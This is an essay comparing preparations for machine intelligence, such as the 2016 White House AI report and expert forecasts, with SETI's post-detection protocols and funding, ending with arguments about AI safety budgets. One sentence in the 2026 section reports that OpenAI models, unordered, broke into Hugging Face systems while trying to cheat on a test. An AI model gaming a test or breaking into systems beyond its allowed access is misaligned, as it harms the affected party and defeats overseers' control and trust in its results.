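In May 2016 the US government set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with representatives from 20 departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA. It belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The White House science office and its partners held five public workshops between May and July, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also asked for written comments and received 161. The subcommittee wrote the council's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which came out on 12 October after a higher committee reviewed it. The process took about five months, which shows how quickly a body can report when it uses existing officials and needs no new law.

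The letter that introduces the report calls it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The report says AGI is at least decades away and describes this as the consensus of private-sector experts. It adds that earlier optimists had often been wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

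From this the Council concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the worries were justified. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". This reasoning is close to the later idea of no-regrets actions and has the same limit. Research on safe systems is useful in either case, but arrangements to pause AI research in an emergency are worth making only if someone thinks the emergency could happen.

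The subcommittee also asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI was getting closer, and they suggested three kinds of milestone:

- A single system handles a broad range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- One method replaces several that researchers had needed for different applications.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, above all "transfer learning", in which a system uses what it has learned from one task to pick up another quickly. For example, a system trained to translate English into Spanish might then easily learn to write poetry in Russian.

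President Obama liked the idea of such benchmarks. In an interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he supposed that AGI might be three to five decades away, if it ever came, and that later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the subject and recommended long-term research.

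### What became of the recommendations

The Council made 23 recommendations. Only one had a deadline. It asked the president's staff to publish a further study of AI and jobs by the end of the year. The White House published that study, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December. The administration that had asked for the work left office a month later.

The other recommendations are harder to trace to later events. The Transportation Department updated its guidance on automated vehicles several times over the next few years, as the Council had advised, but it had already planned to. The Council also wanted a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon revised its directive on them in 2023, but that directive applies to only one department.

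Three recommendations matter most for a preparatory body. The subcommittee was to watch for the milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, the government was to follow progress in other countries, and industry was to tell the government when milestones seemed near. No regular public reports on the milestones seem to have followed, though officials may have reported in private. The Council did not specify how often to report or what anyone should do when a milestone was reached.

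A government that had kept monitoring AI would have had some warning. In June 2017, eight months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for translation systems that became the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals. Models of this type now translate, write poetry and program in many languages using largely the same method. This arguably meets the second and third kinds of milestone, although there is less evidence of progress towards the cleaning robot.

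### The two judgements in 2026

The panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion are harder to share now that Chan and colleagues think AI is probably getting close to one, but nobody has shown that one has begun. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and the clearest failure so far, the break-in at Hugging Face, was much smaller. Infobae reports that no one had ordered the OpenAI models to break in, and that they were trying to cheat on a test. The panel wanted researchers to study this sort of unexpected behaviour. Its concern about AI in cyberattacks was also well founded, as the 2026 AI100 panel lists cybersecurity among the major risks.

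The White House's forecast covers the 20 years to October 2036, so it could still prove right. According to the estimates in the 2026 expert survey, AGI before that date is unlikely but perhaps not "very unlikely". Metaculus users and Demis Hassabis, however, expect it well before then.

In 2016 there was already reason to be less confident that AGI would not come for 20 years. The Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040. Suppose one of them put the chance at 50% by 2040 but, to agree with the White House, at only 10% by 2036. That researcher would be placing 40% of the total probability in four years, and nothing in the report explains why AGI would be so much more likely to arrive then. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years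 ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This gives equal reason to distrust early dates for AGI and confident statements that it will not come for 20 years.

### Do researchers underrate the speed of their own field?

Selman's slides, from about five years after the panel, suggest how this can happen. The panel had seen "no high urgency", but by the time of the slides a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. This was largely due to deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made of simple units, on a great deal of data. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had lacked the computing power and data to make them work. According to Selman, researchers had not predicted the advance, and many had abandoned neural networks. Experts know which methods have failed, so they may be slow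 to notice when one of them starts to work.

Researchers also have an interest in calming the public. The panel wanted to reassure people about radical outcomes, and Horvitz asked in his 2014 memo whether premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. In its 2016 comments to the White House, AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail their work, though it also called research on AI safety urgent. None of this shows that the experts slanted their forecasts, but their interest is a reason to include people whose funding and reputation do not depend on the field.

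Two reviews are weak evidence of a general tendency, especially as they were not independent. The Council cited the AAAI panel, and AAAI helped host one of the Council's workshops. The field's older mistakes were also in the opposite direction, as Simon and Marvin Minsky, both leading researchers, expected far too much too soon. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which the Council also cited, found that most put AGI about 20 years ahead. Perhaps researchers tend to assume recent progress will continue at the same rate, which makes them too hopeful after a success and too cautious after a long disappointment.

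Defenders of the two groups can reply that they reported the evidence of their day. In 2009 machines could barely recognise everyday objects, and in 2016 the best systems still specialised in one task, such as playing Go. A panel that announced an approaching intelligence explosion in 2009 would have been guessing, and earlier false alarms gave it good reason to be careful. Outsiders did not do reliably better. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that the latest panel concluded that few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be in 2026.

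This is a fair defence of the forecasts, but it does not justify treating them as settled. If the evidence of 2009 could go out of date within five years, a later panel needed to review the question again, and AAAI had not arranged one. The White House asked for regular monitoring, but left it to a subcommittee that depended on the next administration's interest. AI100 has a permanent committee and fixed questions, but its next full report is currently due in 2031, after the date by which Metaculus's users expect the first general AI system.

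## How SETI researchers prepared for a detection

Researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, prepared for a detection that may never happen, whereas the AAAI panel and the White House saw little urgency in preparing for machine intelligence. SETI researchers look for radio signals, laser light and other signs of technology beyond Earth, and have confirmed none since the first search in 1960. In 1989 they agreed on a post-detection protocol, a set of rules for whoever finds a signal, and its latest version dates from June 2026.

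### The 1971 conference

In the autumn of 1971, American and Soviet scientists held their first joint conference on SETI, in the Soviet Union. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes an afternoon session there on artificial intelligence and how it might revolutionise or destroy the world.

Astronomers had a professional reason to discuss this. In 1961 Frank Drake, who had carried out the first search, proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people might detect. Most of its factors combine into *R*, the number of such civilisations that appear each year. The last factor, *L*, is the number of years each one lasts. In short form,

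*N* = *R* × *L*

If a civilisation appears every ten years and each lasts 1,000 years, about 100 exist at any time, but only about ten do if each destroys itself within 100 years. A technology that usually ends civilisations could therefore explain why astronomers have not detected any.

The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky had suggested in 1965 that creating "artificial intelligent beings" might be one such fatal crisis. A year later he and the American astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people would very likely build such beings one day, and that they could improve themselves. I. J. Good published a similar idea at about the same time.

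The participants were also thinking about nuclear war. James Elliot of Cornell proposed that the two countries use up their nuclear arsenals in a single explosion far from Earth, producing a flash of X-rays that would signal humanity's existence to distant observers. Charbonneau thinks SETI researchers projected the fears of their own time onto the universe. If she is right, their interest in AI is better evidence of what worried people in 1971 than of what would happen later.

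The meeting does not seem to have produced an organisation to prepare for AI. Preparation for a signal had more lasting institutional support from the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent association of space specialists, which founded its SETI committee in the same year.

### The 1989 declaration

The rules took about four years to write. *New SETI Protocols* (Cooper and Hanks, 2025) traces them to 1985, when Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct that included diplomatic immunity for any visiting aliens. John Billingham of NASA, who chaired the Academy's SETI committee, held a meeting on the subject in Brighton in 1987. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat, then combined the ideas into one text.

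The authors were worried about false claims. Radar and other human transmissions had already fooled searchers, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting \`E.T.' Fraud* warned that people could exploit such signals for publicity. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) has nine principles. An astronomer who picked up a strange signal would follow them in roughly this order:

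1. Check that extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation, and not a natural source or human interference.
2. Tell the other parties to the declaration, so that they can look for the signal from other sites, and inform the national authorities. Nobody makes a public announcement until the parties know whether the evidence is credible.
3. If it is credible, alert astronomers around the world, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and seven international organisations.
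4. Announce the discovery promptly and openly. The discoverer has the privilege of speaking first.
5. Share the data, store it permanently, keep monitoring the signal and ask for international protection of its radio frequency.
6. Send no reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place.

The last principle also provides for an international committee of experts to analyse the evidence and advise on what to tell the public. The committee would be formed only after a credible discovery, but the Academy was to keep an up-to-date list of people willing to serve. This lets a body start work sooner with little effort beforehand, because most of the recruiting is done in advance and the members have no work until a discovery is made. Whether a discovery is credible is a matter of judgement, since the declaration sets no numerical standard for the evidence.

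Six space and astronomy organisations, including the Academy, endorsed the declaration. In *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI*, Michaud (1998) reports that all but one of the significant SETI projects in the United States also adhered to it. He stresses that the signatories were individuals, not governments, and that signing was voluntary.

### The unfinished rules on replying

The declaration left the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. Members of the International Academy of Astronautics began work on one in 1992, and in 1995 the Academy's SETI committee proposed the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The draft was mainly for governments, which would discuss a possible message in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send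 it and what it should contain. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it before transmission. No state was to send a message, or help anyone else send one, until the consultations had taken place.

The plan needed a government to put it on the UN committee's agenda. In about 1996 the Academy's president wrote to the foreign ministers of the committee's member states, asking each to consider introducing the draft. Some showed interest, but Michaud reports that none had agreed, apparently because each wanted another to go first. The Academy presented both texts to the committee in 2000, but the second remained a draft.

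The researchers also disagreed, mostly about whether to send messages before detecting anything. Supporters thought humanity should try to contact other civilisations, while opponents saw this as unauthorised diplomacy that might attract a dangerous one. According to Cooper and Hanks, the argument threatened to split the SETI community. Michael Garrett, the astrophysicist who now chairs the committee, recalls that it became personal, and he is wary of reopening it.

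Michaud thought the UN might not act until a detection was confirmed, but that the draft would at least give governments a starting point. They would have time to use it, because a reply would take years to reach a distant star and a few months' delay would matter little. Governments responding to an AI emergency might not have that much time.

### Three false alarms

Nobody has had to use the later steps of the protocol, but several false alarms tested the early ones. In 1997 the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, detected a possible signal. The press heard about it within 24 hours, before astronomers worked out that it came from SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun.

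The second case began when a star, later known as Boyajian's Star, dimmed in an unusual pattern. One suggestion was that a huge alien structure was passing in front of it. *The Atlantic* reported this possibility before astronomers knew the cause, which turned out to be dust.

The third was a radio signal called BLC-1, which Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, recorded in 2019 while observing the star nearest the sun. It was briefly the most promising candidate anyone had found. *The Guardian* reported it in December 2020, while the team was still checking it. In October 2021 the team published its analysis, concluding that the signal was human interference.

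In all three cases, researchers looked for ordinary explanations and did not announce that they had found aliens, as the declaration asks. Careful scientists might have done the same without it, since a false claim would damage their reputations. Confidentiality worked less well. The 1989 declaration assumed that a group of observatories could check a signal quietly, but Garrett now says that even a small group finds it hard to keep such a secret. In an interview in Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026), he points out that news of the first detection of gravitational waves also leaked.

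### The revisions of 2010 and 2026

The Academy's SETI group adopted a shorter version of the declaration in Prague on 30 September 2010. The SETI League (2010), an organisation of SETI enthusiasts, said that the original had become outdated and that the new version better reflected current technology. It kept the main aims and still dealt mostly with radio searches. It asked signatories not to reply to a signal without first seeking the guidance and consent of a broadly representative international body, such as the UN.

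It soon attracted the same complaint as its predecessor. Forgan and Scholz (2016), in *FoundThem*, argued that news now spread and became distorted much faster than before. MIT Technology Review's *Too Bad We Didn't Find Aliens Before the Internet Was Invented* (2016) describes their alternative. Before starting a search, a team would publish its methods and its criteria for a tentative and a confirmed detection. If it found a candidate signal, it would put the signal and all the data online when it submitted a paper for review. If nobody could confirm the signal, the team would say so publicly. Researchers would also check what information about them was online, to protect their privacy and safety once reporters became interested.

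In 2022 the SETI committee appointed a task group to rewrite the text. Its members were Garrett, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the science communication specialist Carol Oliver. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the consultations. About 15% of the committee commented on the first draft in spring 2025. That August the group asked more than 350 people, including early-career researchers and space lawyers, to comment on a second draft, and received 30 responses.

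The text they presented in October 2025 was still a draft. The SETI committee voted on it between December 2025 and January 2026, and *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports "a very high approval rate among voters". The Academy's trustees then adopted it as the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026), which is dated 1 June and replaces the 2010 version. In its press release, the Academy (2026) claims that the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners, but that is roughly the number invited to comment, not the number who did.

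The basic sequence is still to verify, announce, share the data and wait before replying. The main changes since 1989 are these:

| Subject | 1989 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a detection | A signal or other evidence, with radio as the main case | Any "technosignature", including laser light, waste heat from huge structures and artefacts |
| Who is bound | Parties that sign | Nobody signs; the text is guidance for everyone in the field |
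| While checks continue | Tell the other parties and national authorities, but not the public | No duty to disclose the checks, but researchers may need to speak to correct rumours |
| After confirmation | Notify scientists, the UN and international bodies, then announce | Report promptly to the public, scientists and the UN, with a peer-reviewed report and the data |
| Protection of researchers | None | Institutions should protect staff, who may decline to speak to the media |
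| Reply | None until consultations have taken place | None pending the outcome of consultations through the UN and similar bodies |

The task group removed signatures because it wanted the whole field to take responsibility for the rules. This suits a discoverer who has never heard of the declaration, but it means there is no list of who has promised to follow it. The declaration covers only evidence from beyond Earth's atmosphere. Some committee members, including the astronomer Avi Loeb, wanted it to cover UFOs, but most did not.

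The paper accepted Forgan and Scholz's concern for researchers' safety but not their proposal to publish candidates immediately. If the BLC-1 team had released its data at once, little would have been left to leak and outsiders could have helped find the interference, but the public might have spent months reading about a possible message from the nearest star. Garrett expects deepfakes and automated misinformation to make unverified claims more dangerous, which favours waiting. The leaks suggest that a team that waits needs a public explanation ready from the first day.

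### The committee and its post-detection group

The SETI committee, which has also been called the Permanent Study Group, has more than 90 members from 14 countries. It writes the protocols and organises discussion, but has no power over observatories or governments. Revising them appears to have needed little money. The four people who did it had jobs elsewhere, collected comments through Google Forms and used ChatGPT to help summarise them.

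For many years the committee also had a smaller group to advise anyone who found a signal. CSIRO's *Members of the SETI Post-Detection Committee* lists 18 members of an early version of the group, including the British astronomer Martin Rees and Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute. The physicist Paul Davies later chaired it. Under the terms of reference in the IAA SETI Committee's *SETI Post-Detection*, the group was to prepare for a discovery and advise when one occurred. It reported once a year and could call in outside specialists.

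Davies thought no one outside the Taskgroup was ready for a detection. In his book *The Eerie Silence*, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010), he wrote that governments seemed "completely indifferent" and that the US Congress had cancelled public funding for SETI in 1993. He added that "the Taskgroup is it" for policy on what to do after a detection. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article objected that 17 of the group's 20 members came from English-speaking countries, and another replied that the rest of the world had shown little interest in SETI.

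The group did not last in that form. By 2024 the researchers who wrote the new declaration were writing about re-establishing it, and in June 2026 the Academy announced that it would set up a permanent sub-committee with experts in social science, law and ethics. A standing body can evidently fade if the event it is waiting for does not happen, even when it costs very little. The new sub-committee will face the same difficulty unless it has regular work, such as assessing false alarms.

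### The hub at St Andrews

The University of St Andrews in Scotland founded its SETI Post-Detection Hub in late 2022 to do more of this work between detections. Two of the university's research centres host it, one for planets around other stars and one for global law and governance. By August 2025 it had about 50 members. Some, including Garrett, also serve on the Academy's committee.

The University of St Andrews' *Do you speak extra-terrestrial?* gives the hub a wide remit that includes deciphering messages, drafting protocols and treaties, and assessing the effects on society. Like the Academy, the hub can only advise. Its resources seem modest for these tasks. The coordinator, John Elliott, is an honorary research fellow, usually an unpaid position, and the hub's researchers have asked NASA to pay for more work.

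They made that request in *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025), a paper by 14 researchers led by Kate Genevieve. Universe Today's *Scientists are Planning for Life After Finding Aliens* summarises the paper's six priorities for NASA, which include better detection methods and studies of how different cultures would interpret the news. The paper compares searching without a post-detection hub to landing on the Moon with no plan for retrieving the astronauts. This slightly overstates the case for a hub, because NASA knew it would have to bring the astronauts back, whereas SETI researchers don't know whether they will ever detect anything.

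### Rules without enforcement

Garrett concedes that the Academy cannot enforce any of its principles. Davies made the same point about the earlier text, writing that nothing could stop an astronomer from going straight to the press or a government. But Davies thought the discoverer would most likely be a SETI researcher, who would probably follow the procedure. Garrett, however, now expects the discovery to come from an astronomer who is looking for something else and may never have read the declaration. He hopes such a person would find it quickly and ask for advice.

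The rule against replying is easier to break than the rule on verification, because one transmission is enough and nobody can recall it. Michaud responded in 1998 that few people had access to a powerful enough transmitter. Some researchers have suggested keeping a signal's position in the sky secret so nobody would know where to aim a reply. But other astronomers need the position to confirm the discovery, and secrecy would conflict with the declaration's commitment to openness.

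The University of St Andrews objects that the older protocols were unenforceable and too general to guide a real response. The 2026 text partly accepts this criticism and promises a code of conduct and separate guidelines on best practice. Plans for a reply are still the least developed part of the preparations. The 1989 text left the procedure for consultations to "a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement", and the 2026 text repeats the phrase almost exactly. After 37 years, nobody has settled who would take part, how they would decide or what would happen if they disagreed.

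Governments could settle this, but none has adopted the protocols. The university points out that the UN does have procedures for asteroids that might hit Earth. Asteroids have struck before, and astronomers can calculate the risk from a particular one, which probably makes it easier for officials to justify preparing.

Garrett gave Cooper and Hanks another reason for writing rules without waiting for governments. He said that many groups with no experience of SETI were discussing what should happen after a detection, and that his committee did not want outsiders telling it how to do its work. He accepts that society, not astronomers alone, should decide what to do after a discovery. The researchers have mostly kept to that division of responsibility, and have made much more progress on their own part. They can check a signal and publish the evidence themselves, but a decision about replying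 needs governments that have so far had no reason to take part.

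## SETI's funding as a measure of how much a body would need

SETI researchers wrote their post-detection rules with very little money, but the search itself has received much more. Its funding suggests an argument about how much to spend on preparing for machine intelligence:

1. Governments and donors have paid substantial sums to look for extraterrestrial intelligence, which may not exist.
2. Machine intelligence is more likely to appear, and will probably appear sooner.
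3. The likelier and nearer an event is, the more it is worth spending to prepare for it.
4. A body that prepares for machine intelligence should therefore get at least as much money as SETI.

Several writers have made parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published all of it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, comes closest with its proposal for a "Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute". The Center models it on the SETI Institute, which it notes received funding from both NASA and private donors. An article in Big Think compares the dangers rather than the budgets, arguing that an alien intelligence built on Earth is "likely far more dangerous than those from afar" because it would know everything about people from the start.

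*Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, an essay on the AI researcher Andrew Critch's website, describes an observer looking at Earth from outside. If humans were about to replace themselves as the planet's most intelligent agents, the observer might expect them to spend 1% of their effort, or at least 0.1%, thinking about it.

### What SETI has received

NASA spent $58 million developing radio equipment for a survey of the sky, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and began observing in October 1992. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SETI Institute* (2019) reports that the survey was due to receive $100 million over ten years. Congress ended its funding after one year.

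The amount at stake in 1993 was small. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the Senate voted 77 to 23 to remove SETI's $12.3 million from an $87 billion spending bill, and that the final version allowed $1 million, solely to close the programme down. Cost was probably not the only reason for the cut. In 1992, congressional staff had told The Scientist that SETI had a "giggle factor", since politicians could make the news by joking about little green men. One congressman called the programme a "ridiculous luxury".

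Over the next 25 years, NASA gave three grants totalling $1.6 million for research on direct searches. Congress's ban had lasted only a year, but some NASA officials still believed that the law prevented them from paying for searches. The auditors could not establish whether this confusion or NASA's other priorities explained the lack of money. A House bill in 2018 would have provided at least $10 million a year for two years, but Congress left this money out of the final spending law.

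Private donors kept the search going. WEKU (2011), a public radio station, reported that Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute and her colleagues had spent almost as much time looking for money as for aliens. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, helped pay for the Allen Telescope Array, a dedicated group of radio dishes in California. According to *Spending the SETI Institute's $200 Million Gift* (Cooper, Patane and Chokali, 2023), the array was meant to have 350 dishes, but the money ran out at 42, and it shut down for a time in 2011.

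Two much larger commitments followed. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Listen, to which his foundation committed $100 million over ten years. Franklin Antonio, an early employee of the chip maker Qualcomm, died in 2022 and left the SETI Institute $200 million. He had already given at least $4.7 million to the telescope array, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Major Bequest Finally Puts the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence on Solid Financial Ground* (2023).

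| Period | Source and purpose | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1993 | NASA, developing the survey equipment | $58 million | Spread over several years |
| From 1992, for ten years | NASA survey as planned | $100 million, mostly never paid | $10 million |
| 25 years to 2019 | NASA grants for direct searches | $1.6 million | $64,000 |
| 2012–2019 | Antonio's gifts to the telescope array | At least $4.7 million | About $600,000 |
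| 2015–2025 | Breakthrough Listen | $100 million committed | $10 million |
| From 2023 | Antonio's bequest, kept as an endowment | $200 million | $8 million, if the institute spends 4% a year |

The table is incomplete because it leaves out Allen's contributions and most searches outside the United States. It also leaves out the SETI Institute's other NASA money. In 2018 the institute had 85 NASA awards worth about $81 million, but they paid for work such as planetary science and education, so counting them as SETI funding would greatly overstate what the search received.

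Breakthrough Listen's spending is uncertain. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes the $100 million as a commitment, while Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* calls it an "outlay". In November 2023, with well over a year of the programme still to go, Cooper and his co-authors wrote as if it had already spent the full amount. None of these sources is an audited account, so $10 million a year is approximate.

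The programme could do a lot with its money because it used telescopes that other people had built. It began observing five months after its launch. Its engineers later attached computers to arrays such as MeerKAT in South Africa, which let them search for signals while other astronomers made their own observations. A preparatory body could save money similarly if AI companies gave it access to their models and a government lent it computing power. But it might have to wait for these savings. Breakthrough Listen planned its shared searches from the beginning, and they took more than five years to become its main method.

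### Is this a large amount?

Frank Drake, who carried out the first search, did not think so. In October 2015, three months after Milner's announcement, Drake appeared on stage with Milner and said that SETI was in dire straits. Business Insider's *The man leading the search for alien life says Silicon Valley dropped the ball* quotes him as saying it was "stupid" to have only 20 people working on such an important question "on a shoe-string budget". His complaint was consistent with Milner's funding, because the money went to a programme run with the University of California, Berkeley, and none of it to the SETI Institute, where Drake worked.

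Even with Milner's support, SETI was cheap by the standards of publicly funded science. NASA spent about $600 million on research in 2017, mostly through grants and similar agreements, which was about sixty times Breakthrough Listen's yearly rate. Milner's $100 million matched the sum NASA had planned in the early 1990s in nominal terms, but it bought much less because US consumer prices had since risen by more than 60%.

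The astronomer Martin Rees, who chairs Breakthrough Listen's advisory group, told the BBC that governments should consider giving SETI a few million, since the Large Hadron Collider had cost billions of pounds and had not found particles beyond the existing theory of physics. A PJ Media columnist who repeated his remarks in 2020 replied that this would not be a modest amount and that Congress should mostly stay out until researchers could prove the concept.

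The first step of the argument is therefore weaker than it sounds. Congress, which spends on the American public's behalf, decided that $12.3 million was too much. Most of the money since then has come from two rich men, whose choices are weak evidence of what society as a whole thinks the search is worth. Milner said in 2015 that he was paying partly because "no one else was doing it".

People also fund SETI and safety work for different reasons. A donor may support a search out of curiosity, and the work can be useful even if it finds no aliens. Breakthrough Listen's researchers used machine learning to find 72 previously unknown radio bursts from a source in a distant galaxy. A preparatory body is more like insurance. Someone might reasonably pay more for a telescope than for a planning committee and still think machine intelligence is the more important subject.

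If SETI's funding is nevertheless the minimum, the argument supports a body costing about $10 million a year. That is enough to run a real organisation, but far less than the 0.1% of world effort in the essay on Critch's site, which would have been $75 billion a year when the essay was written.

### Searching and preparing a response

Nearly all of SETI's money has paid for searching. When Milner launched Breakthrough Listen, he also announced Breakthrough Message, a discussion of how people should communicate with aliens and a competition to write the best message. Physics Today's *SETI gets a $100 million boost from philanthropy* reported prizes of $1 million, one hundredth of the amount committed to searching.

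Other work on a response has been similarly small. *SETI Institute Launches Lab to Study Human Dimensions of Finding Life Beyond Earth* (Oxford, 2026) describes a group the institute started in April to study how people should communicate a discovery and respond to it. The group has two directors and an initial three research fellows. If all five worked full time and each cost $175,000 a year, the lab would need less than $900,000 a year for staff. The hub at St Andrews and the committee that wrote the protocols rely largely on people with other jobs.

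A comparison with AI should separate searching from preparing a response. AI companies do the equivalent of searching, since they are trying to bring machine intelligence about. A preparatory body would work on the response, and SETI spends perhaps a million dollars a year on that, much less than it spends on searching.

Some preparation, however, resembles searching. When Breakthrough Listen picked up the promising signal BLC-1, its staff developed what became the programme's standard procedure for testing such candidates. The work required specialists, computers and a lot of stored data. A body that tests AI models for agreed warning signs would have similar needs, so $10 million a year is the better comparison. A body that only writes contingency plans and holds meetings would need a budget closer to that of the million-dollar lab.

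### AI safety spending since 2015

In 2015, work on the risks of AI received much less than SETI by this measure. GiveWell, which advises donors, reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that two of the main groups working on the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Breakthrough Listen's annual funding was five times their combined budgets. Elon Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, but this was a single donation.

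The gap closed quickly. The essay on Critch's site, apparently from early 2017, estimated that the world was spending about $9 million a year on alignment research for human-level AI and related activities. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The estimate used a broad definition, but it suggests the whole field had nearly caught up with Breakthrough Listen. By 2023, annual spending on AI safety had reached $100 million to $200 million, ten to twenty times Breakthrough Listen's rate, according to an estimate cited in Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*.

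Governments had begun to contribute by then. In 2023 the UK announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, more than Milner committed for a decade. Lee puts the 2024 budget of the US equivalent, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), at $10 million, the same as one year of funding for Breakthrough Listen.

Funding to prepare for machine intelligence overtook SETI's several years ago, so anyone who wants a new body has to show that it would add something to the existing work. Supporters can reply that most of this money pays for technical research, and that a body to coordinate governments or plan for emergencies may still be missing. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a gap in the existing work, so the comparison with SETI is unnecessary.

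Spending on AI is far larger than any of these figures. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. The top of the 2023 range for AI safety spending, $200 million, is less than 0.03% of that. This comparison understates safety's share, because safety spending has probably grown since 2023 and much of the capital spending is on data centres that also run ordinary online services. But even if safety spending had increased tenfold, it would still be under 0.3%.

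### Why a ratio does not set the budget

A ratio shows that one budget is small compared with another. It does not show what more money would achieve. For that, let *D* be the damage a disaster would do and *p*(*s*) its probability when the body has a budget of *s*. Increasing the budget by Δ*s* is worth it if

*D* × [*p*(*s*) − *p*(*s* + Δ*s*)] > Δ*s*

Given the $10 trillion of damage assumed earlier, spending another $10 million is justified if it lowers the probability of that damage by more than one in a million, however large or small the probability is to begin with. The extra money would therefore be justified for a 0.01% risk that it would halve, but not for a 10% risk that it could not reduce.

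Antonio's bequest, for example, was enough for the SETI Institute to make its telescope array much bigger. A shortage of money had clearly held the array back, but the institute decided to invest the bequest and spend the income on researchers' jobs, better receivers and PhD students, among other things. Its chief executive, Bill Diamond, told Cooper and colleagues that he would like to go from 42 dishes to 64, which would greatly improve the array's sensitivity, but that he saw no need for the 300 or so in the original plan.

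For AI, there may be too few qualified people. The $9 million in the 2017 estimate was spread over 44 projects. Half of the 24 technical projects had $100,000 a year or less, which might pay for one researcher. Together the 24 spent $5 million, enough for 25 researchers at $200,000 each. A government that had tried to hire 150 specialists then would have had to train new ones or take them from existing projects, which would mostly have moved the work elsewhere. Far more people work on the subject in 2026, but AI companies compete for them.

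Training takes years, which is one argument for spending before the need is urgent. Andrew Siemion, who led Breakthrough Listen's science team, hoped that its PhD students would eventually sit on research grant committees and support more SETI. A preparatory body could likewise begin with fellowships and expand as the fellows gained experience.

Other tasks need authority more than money. A testing team with twice the budget still couldn't get into a company that refused access. A law requiring access might help the team more than another $10 million, and cost the government very little. But a body with the right to inspect AI systems could still lack staff able to understand them.

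### The Belief-Consistency letter

Lee's letter to policymakers compares the US military budget of about $800 billion with the $100 million budget for AI safety. The ratio is 8,000 to 1, so Lee argues that anyone content with these budgets must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk.

If the military risk to a powerful country is equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, dividing by 8,000 gives a 0.001% chance for AI. The surveys Lee cites give much higher figures, with medians of 2.1% for superforecasters, 5% for the public and between 5% and 12% for AI experts. Lee adds that simply disagreeing with the surveys does not justify an estimate below 0.001%. If there were even a 0.05% chance that further study would convince a policymaker that the risk was 2%, the policymaker's present estimate would have to be at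 least 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%.

This last step is sound and is a useful reply to anyone who dismisses the danger with great confidence. The budgets are less carefully matched, because the military figure covers only the United States, while the $100 million is an estimate of safety spending worldwide. With only the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget, the ratio would be 80,000 to 1. The surveys also asked about different things, since the lower expert figure was for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

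The larger difficulty is the link between risk and spending. One reader objected that the budgets imply only that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful, which is a different belief. Lee acknowledges assuming that a 10% increase in either budget would reduce the corresponding risk by about the same proportion. If that were always true, it would be best to divide the money in proportion to the risks. A 5% risk from AI and an 8% military risk would then justify spending $500 billion a year on alignment, 2,500 times the highest estimate of what the world spent in 2023. It is hard to believe anyone could spend that much well, so the assumption probably fails long before the budgets are proportional to the risks.

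Lee has a good answer to the claim that money should wait until someone knows the solution. If an enemy built swarms of drones that could destroy every tank and ship, and no defence had worked yet, a country would keep paying people to look for one rather than cut its military budget. Lee also argues that a 50% chance of the money being useful would only halve its expected value, which is far too little to explain a ratio of 8,000.

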